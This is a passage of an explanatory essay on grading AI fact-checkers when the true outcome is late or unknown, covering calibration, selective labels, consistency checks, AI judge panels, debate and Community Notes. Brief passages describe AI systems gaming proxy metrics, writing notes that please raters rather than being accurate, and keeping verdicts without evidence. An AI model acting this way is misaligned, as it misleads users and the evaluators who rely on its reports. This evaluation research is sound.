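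Soft labels can also understate uncertainty, because they record disagreement between labellers and miss any doubt the labellers share. If five labellers each think a claim is 70% likely to be true and have to choose between "true" and "false", all five will choose "true", and the soft label will be 100% "true".

One way to tell a disagreement about the world from one about words is to ask what would narrow it. More evidence can narrow the first kind, while the second, like the dispute over whether Zelenskyy wore a suit, needs a definition. The right advice for a user is to wait in the first case and to ask what the claim means in the second. An evaluator can separate the two by writing out the competing readings, getting a label for each and asking the system for a probability on each. Where that is impractical, the soft label is still better than a forced majority label, as long as nobody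 reads it as the probability that the claim is true.

### Claims that never get a label

A scoring rule can only use the claims that settle, and those are often the easy ones. Suppose a test has 1,000 claims, 700 easy and 300 hard. All the easy claims settle, and the system is right on 90% of them. Only 60 of the hard claims settle, and the system is right on half of the hard claims, whether or not they settle.

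| | Claims | Settled | Right among the settled | Chance of settling | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 700 | 630 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard | 300 | 60 | 30 | 0.2 | 5 |

Measured accuracy is 660 out of 760, or 86.8%. Over all 1,000 claims, the system is right on 630 + 150 = 780, or 78%.

The standard correction weights each settled claim by the inverse of its chance of settling, so that each settled hard claim stands in for five:

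(630 × 1 + 30 × 5) / (700 × 1 + 60 × 5) = 780 / 1,000 = 78%

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because 60 claims now carry 30% of the weight. The margin of error grows from about ±2.4 points to about ±4. The correction also depends on knowing the chance that a claim settles. An evaluator who put that chance at 40% for hard claims would use a weight of 2.5 and get an estimate of 83%.

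The selective labels problem arises when people's decisions determine which outcomes become known. It is named after *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, which uses bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if a judge releases that defendant, so the known outcomes come from defendants judges thought safe. Medical researchers have known a version of the problem as verification bias since the 1980s, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If only patients who already look ill get the definitive test, a study of those patients gives a misleading estimate of a cheaper test's accuracy. In news, fact-checkers decide which outcomes anyone will see.

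### When the weighting fails

The correction works only if the settled claims in each group are typical of the unsettled ones and every claim has some chance of settling.

The first assumption fails if the 60 hard claims settled because they were easier than the rest. Perhaps each had a document that both a fact-checker and the system could find. If the system was right on only 30% of the other 240, its true accuracy is 73%, but the weighted estimate is still 78%. Dividing the claims into finer groups would help if the dataset recorded which ones had a document. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains why no adjustment works when the factor that determines which claims settle is unrecorded. For example, a fact-checker may have dropped a claim because a source stopped answering the phone, which no dataset will record.

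The second assumption fails for claims that nobody can settle, such as many of the reports of voter intimidation that fact-checkers passed over in 2022. Reweighting the labeled claims can't correct for a kind of claim that is never labeled. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the assumption is rarely reasonable in problems like this one, because experts consistently make the same decision on some kinds of cases.

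Without either assumption, the evaluator can still bound the system's accuracy. It is 66% if the system was wrong on all 240 unsettled claims and 90% if it was right on all of them. That range is too wide to rank two good systems, but reporting it keeps readers from mistaking 86.8% for a precise figure.

Checking a random sample of the unsettled claims narrows the range. Suppose the evaluator pays experts for their best judgement on 50 of the 240, and they agree with the system on 20. The estimated accuracy is then (660 + 0.4 × 240) / 1,000 = 75.6%, with a margin of about three points if the experts are right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes a similar approach to patients whose recovery nobody will ever observe because of how doctors treated them. It uses ordinary measures where the outcome is known and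 expert judgement where it isn't, and keeps the two sets separate. That makes sense for news too, since an expert's guess about an unsettled claim is a weaker label than an official report.

### Labels that are only late

Delay creates a similar bias even if every claim eventually settles. Suppose there are 100 claims, each that a different minister will resign by 31 December, and 40 will prove true. By the end of June, 20 of the ministers have resigned, so 20 claims have settled, all true. A program that always answers "true" is 100% accurate on the settled claims in June, but 40% accurate in January, when all 100 have settled. Weighting can't correct the June figure because no false claim has settled yet.

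Paleka and colleagues found that this fault gave away the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10% in another. To avoid it, they propose using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. For news claims, that means grading a whole batch at a deadline and leaving out claims that only one kind of evidence could ever settle.

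If the evaluator keeps such claims, even a proper score stops rewarding honest estimates. Suppose 60% of true claims eventually settle but only 20% of false ones. This might happen with rumours of secret meetings, which a leak can confirm but almost nothing can refute. A system that estimates a rumour is 50% likely to be true then gets its best expected score by reporting 75%.

### How well models know what they know

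A system is well calibrated if, of the claims it calls 80% likely, about 80% turn out true. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. If a second forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and everyone else 0.5%, and one of the five wins, that forecaster is worse calibrated but has told people much more. In that case, the second forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

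Qazi and colleagues ran the largest of these studies to use real fact-checks, with claims in 47 languages. They found that small models were confident but often wrong, while large ones were usually right despite being hesitant. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which less competent people overrate themselves. Meta's Llama-2-7B gave definite verdicts on up to 88% of claims and was right on around 60% of those.

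The study gives good evidence that small models answered too readily, but its evidence that large models were underconfident is weak because it measured confidence by how often a model gave a definite verdict. GPT-4o gave a definite verdict 38% of the time and was right in 89% of those cases, but the gap between these figures shows nothing about calibration. The fact-checker instructions told the models to answer "true" or "false" only when absolutely certain. By that standard, GPT-4o was overconfident, since 11% of its definite verdicts were wrong. The annotators also counted "probably false" as no verdict, so the study discarded the wording models use to express probability.

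The nine models had no web search, and the newest model dates from 2024. Their definite verdicts were less accurate on the 2,112 claims from after their training data ended. The researchers also removed every claim with an intermediate rating such as "misleading", so the test covers few of the claims on which professionals disagree.

In more recent studies, models state their confidence as a number. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), 11 models gave an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and gave the probability that the guess was close enough. Official life tables supply the true probability, so researchers can score the stated one without waiting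 for an outcome. When the guess had to fall within one year, the models averaged 34% confidence against a true chance of about 10%. Models that reason before answering were much better calibrated on this task overall, with an error of 0.04 against 0.15 for the others.

None of this material was news, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. But unsettled claims are hard by nature, so if the pattern holds, stated confidence will be least reliable on the claims where a user most needs it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 frontier models with the Brier score and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) found that in languages with little training data, every method it tested for reading confidence from a model's internal probabilities was poor at telling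 true claims from false ones. Even a well-calibrated number is of little use in those languages, because it is nearly the same for true and false claims.

Missing labels also bias calibration results. If the system in the example of 1,000 claims had stated 87% confidence in every verdict, it would look almost perfectly calibrated on the 760 settled claims but be nine points overconfident across all 1,000. Adjusting its confidence to fit the settled claims would not fix that error. Moon found a related problem with trivia questions. At a credit of 0.75, a confidence threshold adjusted on one set and applied to another did worse than giving the model the option to answer "I abstain".

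## Checking verdicts before the outcome is known

Proper scores, soft labels and weights all require labels for at least some of the claims. Until those labels exist, an evaluator has to use a proxy, such as whether a system's answers are consistent with each other or whether other judges agree with them. A proxy is useful if systems that do well on it also tend to be right later. The false story about REN is a good test of each proxy because it was well sourced and widely believed on the afternoon of the blackout.

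### Probabilities that have to fit together

Suppose a chatbot gives a 45% chance that an oversupply of solar power caused a blackout and, when asked separately, a 70% chance that it did not. The two should add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong. An evaluator can see this months before engineers report the cause. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this idea to test two OpenAI models on questions about the future.

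| Check | What should hold | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | A forecast of the 100-metre world record never gets slower in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

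For the first two checks, a strong violation is a gap of more than 20 percentage points. Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations. When a prompt told GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite, its failure rate fell to 2.9% on negation but rose to 17.3% on paraphrases and 68.6% on Bayes' rule. The paraphrase and Bayes' rule checks used only 104 and 51 sets of questions, so the rises may be noise, but there is no sign that reducing failures on one check reduces them on the others.

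A failed check proves that the system made an error somewhere, but not that it is a bad system. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any person. In rare cases, its estimate of a player's winning chances changed by up to 69% when they rotated or mirrored the board, which should make no difference. A passed check proves even less, since a chatbot that gave the REN story a 95% chance and its negation 5% would have been perfectly consistent whether or not the story was true.

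Consistency could still be a useful proxy if consistent forecasters are usually more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with ten checks. They treat a forecaster's probabilities as prices and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. If *p* is the probability given to a claim and *q* the probability given to its negation, the profit is

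−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

The measure is 0.024 for the chatbot that answered 45% and 70%, and the researchers count 0.01 or more as a failure. The same gap gives a larger value when an answer is near 0% or 100%. Answers of 50% and 60% miss a total of 100% by ten points and give 0.010, while 89% and 1% also miss it by ten points but give 0.057.

They then compared these violations with Brier scores on 242 resolved questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

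| Check | Correlation with Brier score, platform questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions | Can a forecaster pass by always answering 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

The last column suggests why some checks work better than others. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question gives no information, but it passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the fourth check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. On the news questions, the three checks it fails had the highest correlations with accuracy.

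Part of the correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions, not far below the values in the bottom row. A second measure of inconsistency correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66, so the checks probably provide some information beyond a model's general ability.

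Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make them more consistent with one another. The forecasts improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or on real outcomes. It is therefore safer to use consistency to find errors than to make it a target for developers, who could raise the score without improving the verdicts.

### Panels of AI judges

A second common proxy is agreement among models. An evaluator has several models judge whether a verdict is right and trusts it if they all mark it correct. This works well if the models make different mistakes, but adding more models helps little if they all make the same ones.

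Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how little. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent judges who would carry the same information is

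*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The nine judges were right more often, 90.9% of the time, when they all gave the same answer. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable answers to pairs on which the 100 people were split, since Kohli deliberately included many such pairs.

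In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) studied the mistake that matters most in fact-checking, accepting a false claim. They took true claims from FEVER and made false versions by changing a number or swapping a name. They then had three small open models judge the claims from memory and compared several ways of using their votes.

| A claim is accepted if | False numbers accepted | True claims accepted (number set) | False names accepted | True claims accepted (name set) |
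|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most judges accept it | 42.7% | 58.1% | 11.9% | 63.9% |
| All judges accept it | 20.1% | 27.3% | 3.5% | 39.4% |
| All accept it, or they disagree and then accept it after seeing a reference | 20.1% | 76.2% | 3.5% | 84.1% |
| Most accept it, and then accept it again after seeing a reference | 0% | 58.1% | 0% | 63.9% |

The third row shows a common way to save money, which is to properly check only the claims that judges disagree about. This cannot catch a false claim that all the judges accept. In the number set, where half the claims were true, a claim that all three judges accepted was true only about 58% of the time (27.3 out of every 47.4). For names, the figure was about 92%. A panel's agreement can therefore be fairly good evidence for one kind of claim and nearly no evidence for another.

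Larger models did not solve the problem. A panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims, compared with 10 for the small panel. References helped with these claims, but their quality mattered. When the references came from a simple search tool instead of the dataset's makers, the small panel accepted about 2% of the false claims, but its acceptance of true ones fell from 60% to around 30%.

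Zhou and Lin recommend first testing a panel of judges on labelled claims. If the judges tend to miss the same falsehoods, every claim they accept should go to a second check with references. The test has to be repeated as the claims change. In one experiment, a panel that had passed the test on one kind of claim accepted up to 43% of false claims of another kind.

For breaking news, a reliable reference may not exist yet. On the afternoon of the blackout, the judges would probably have used the Reuters story as their reference.

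### Paying people to predict each other

Economists have looked for ways to reward good answers when nobody will ever know the truth. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Under Prelec's assumptions, people get the best expected score by answering honestly, even if their view is unusual, whereas rewarding agreement with the majority would push them to hide it.

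Suppose 100 journalists are asked on the evening of 28 April whether REN blamed the weather. Thirty have phoned REN, know that it did not, and say "no". They expect 25% of the group to say "no", because they realise that most people have only read the news. The other 70 say "yes" and expect 10% to say "no". An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its actual share and the geometric mean of its predicted shares.

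| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, REN did not | 30% | 13% | ln(0.30 / 0.132) = 0.82 |
| Yes, REN did | 70% | 85% | ln(0.70 / 0.852) = −0.20 |

The minority wins because it knows something and also knows that others don't. But if nobody had phoned REN, all 100 might have said "yes" and predicted that 95% would. The false answer would then have been slightly more common than predicted and earned a small positive score. The full method adds a second score for accurate predictions.

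Most of the evidence for the method is about honesty. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports studies that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, and the method heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise them. That is a good test for bluffing, but a journalist was not bluffing if they sincerely believed Reuters. Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* says a big advantage of the method is that nobody running it ever has to learn the truth, so it works for almost any topic. For a grader, this is also the weakness, because the method would not reveal a mistake that everyone shares.

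Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose splitting forecasters into two teams and scoring each person by the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, the best strategy is to do the same.

Their own example shows how this can fail. Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. A lazy forecast is 0, a quick search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. Agreeing on any of these numbers is a stable outcome, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, only 500 million is stable.

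Anna's diligence does not help if the serious work leads everyone to the same wrong answer. Suppose the two teams judged the REN story, with medians of 80% and 85%.

| Forecast that the REN story is true | Reciprocal score against a median of 85% | Brier score once REN's denial is known |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (a typical member of the other team) | 0.0025 | 0.64 |
| 10% (someone who phoned REN) | 0.56 | 0.01 |

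Lower is better in both columns, so the best-informed person gets by far the worst reciprocal score. Karger and colleagues recognise this problem with private information and suggest using large teams whose members share what they know. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%, but people who read the same news agencies don't search independently.

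In the main experiment, 1,284 participants forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, about four weeks ahead. One group was promised prizes for accuracy, another was promised prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third was given no reason to be accurate. The first two groups had almost the same median error (−0.53 and −0.52 on a standardised scale where lower is better), and both beat the third (−0.34). On a second measure that used the whole range of each forecast, the group with accuracy prizes did somewhat better.

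*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this design was closer to scoring against a proxy than to true reciprocal scoring. The participants were predicting the forecasts of a panel of proven experts, not each other's, and the superforecasters in the study were competing for prizes based on real outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that people will work hard to match good forecasters, but not that two teams with only each other to predict would stay close to the truth. Two AI models scored against each other would be even less likely to do so if their errors are as correlated as those Kohli measured.

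### Debate between two AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a claim and a judge decides who is right. If exposing a false argument is easier than defending one, the judge should decide more accurately than with a single adviser. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* with 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks.

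The study included 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Each person first judged a claim as true or false and stated their confidence. They then went through three rounds with either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing a randomly chosen side, and judged the claim again. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

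| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Single adviser, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Single adviser, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate scored ten points higher than the single adviser overall, although its lead among sceptical judges was not statistically significant. Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335 for the single adviser. This is only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always being 50% sure.

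The two groups of judges weren't quite comparable. The 51 people who judged debates had all judged single advisers first, and the researchers had picked them for their thoughtful answers. Their starting accuracy was only slightly higher, so selecting them this way probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but thoughtful people may gain more from hearing both sides.

The comparison also depends on how often the single adviser is right, which the design fixed at about half the time. Judges were right in 84% of sessions with a correct adviser and 37% of sessions with a wrong one. If judges reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would have beaten debate. Many chatbots are right more often than that on ordinary questions. Debate's advantage should therefore be largest on hard claims, or when a user has reason to suspect the system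 is arguing for the wrong side.

Rahman and colleagues took the correct answers from Check-COVID, a dataset of claims verified against scientific papers. They removed claims whose truth depended on the date, and gave the debaters a pool of sources in which reliable ones backed the true side and unreliable ones the false side. These choices suit a study of persuasion, but they meant that good evidence for the truth was always available. By contrast, on the afternoon of the blackout, the debater defending the REN story could have cited Reuters, CNN and the Guardian, while the opposing debater would have had little to cite.

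AI judges told to act like particular participants scored 78.5% after debates, better than the people did, while GPT-4o without such a role scored 69.8%. A further test on climate claims used only AI judges. About 80% of those claims were true, so a judge would need to score above 80% to beat answering "true" every time.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes on X depend on another kind of agreement. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. X publishes its method, and the core of it is a formula that predicts how each rater will rate each note:

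predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Ratings run from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), and μ is the overall average. *i*ᵤ measures how generous the rater is, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the algorithm infers from past ratings. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, measures the note's appeal across viewpoints. In the basic version, X shows a note when *i*ₙ reaches about 0.40.

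Suppose that μ is 0.2, and that 90 raters at +1 on the viewpoint scale call a note helpful while 10 raters at −1 call it unhelpful. A simple vote would give it 90% approval. But the formula fits these ratings exactly with *i*ₙ = 0.3 and *f*ₙ = 0.5, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. The note's appeal is below the threshold, so it stays hidden. A note that both sides rated 0.7 on average would have an *i*ₙ of 0.5 and would appear. (The real calculation also penalises large values, which shifts the numbers somewhat.)

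This removes one shared cause of error, political loyalty, and makes it hard for one side to take over the system, but it can't remove errors that both sides make. Few people had a political reason to doubt the REN story on the first afternoon, so a note repeating it could have won support from both sides. An accurate note on a divisive subject may also never appear because one side rejects it.

An evaluator who uses notes as labels has to check their dates. X recalculates a note's status as new ratings arrive, so a note can appear and later disappear, and X generally locks the status two weeks after the note is written. X would have locked the status of a note on the solar claim from 30 April 2025 by the middle of May, ten months before the expert panel's final report, so a locked status may still be wrong.

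Since July 2025, X has also let AI programs write notes, though human raters still decide which ones appear. This could get notes onto more posts sooner. But an AI writer that learns from the ratings learns to write notes that raters from both sides approve, which is only partly the same as writing accurate ones. If raters ask a chatbot whether a note is true, the human check also becomes less independent. Grok already cites Community Notes in its answers, so grading Grok against notes may mean grading it against its own source.

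### Removing the evidence that a verdict cites

An evaluator can also check whether the sources a system cites affected its verdict. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) give a model a claim and a set of sentences, and ask for a verdict and the sentences it is based on. They then delete the cited sentences and ask again, up to four times. A model that relies on its evidence should soon switch to "not enough evidence".

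The table shows how much of its original accuracy each system kept on FEVER claims that were true or false. Lower figures in the last two columns mean the verdicts depended more on the evidence.

| | Accuracy with all the evidence | Share kept after one deletion | Share kept after four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
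| Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained to abstain without evidence | 96% | 1% | 0% |

The fourth row is the most worrying. Ordinary training on fact-checking examples made the model much more accurate, but its verdicts barely depended on whether it had the evidence. A test of accuracy alone could not have distinguished it from the model in the last row.

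A model may be right to keep its verdict after one deletion, because another sentence may support the same conclusion. Deng and colleagues note that FEVER's annotators did not mark every useful sentence. After four deletions, other support is less likely to remain, and the models are probably relying on what they learned in training. That may give the right answer for a famous fact, but it can't for an event from this morning, so a news system that keeps its verdict after losing all its evidence is guessing.

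Training a model to abstain also lowered its accuracy outside FEVER. On climate claims, it was right 75% of the time, against 84% for a model with ordinary fine-tuning. It presumably abstained on some claims that the other model got right from memory.

A system can pass this test and still give the wrong verdict. For example, a chatbot would get a perfect score if it rated the REN story true because of the Reuters article and stopped doing so once the article was removed. The test shows that a verdict depends on its sources, so someone still has to check whether those sources are reliable.

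Automatic checks on a system's reasoning can also make its verdicts worse. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims through a fact-checking system built on a small open model. The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that it should have judged true or false, although it had found the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself abstained on 15 of those 33. On the other 18 it gave a definite verdict, but the system's rules overturned it, usually because the verdict did not match the model's notes on its sources.

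One of the claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country. The model found the right sentence and reasoned correctly that it refuted the claim, but then gave the verdict "supported". One of the rules for checking verdicts changed this to "not enough information" because no source supported the claim. The first verdict was indeed wrong, but the correct answer was already in the model's reasoning. On claims from AVeriTeC, these rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65%. An evaluator who scores reasoning should therefore record separately whether the system found the evidence, read it correctly and reported its own conclusion.

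### Training on outcomes once they arrive

Developers can also use outcomes to improve the next system, by storing a model's forecasts, waiting for the answers and rewarding the model for good probabilities. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on questions drawn from news articles. The training improved the model's accuracy, calibration and consistency, and it matched much larger commercial models on later events. Pushing a model towards consistency did not make it more accurate, so consistency is probably mostly a by-product of forecasting well.

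The researchers used past events and limited the model to an archive of older news, so they did not have to wait for these outcomes. This method carries the same risk of temporal leakage as any backtest, and it favours questions that the news settles quickly. In a training set drawn from one summer's articles, a claim like the one about solar power would either be missing or be labelled according to early reports. A model trained on early labels can learn to predict the first version of a story, even though users want the final version.

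Claims that settle slowly are also a poor source of feedback because each one provides little information. Suppose the right probability for a certain kind of claim is 60% and a model always says 70%. Its average Brier score is only 0.01 worse than if it said 60%, while luck moves the difference on a single claim by about 0.1. Detecting the error reliably takes around 370 settled claims. A developer can collect that many sports results in a weekend, but 370 comparable claims about the causes of blackouts, the origins of viruses or the effects of air strikes may take decades to settle, and some never will.
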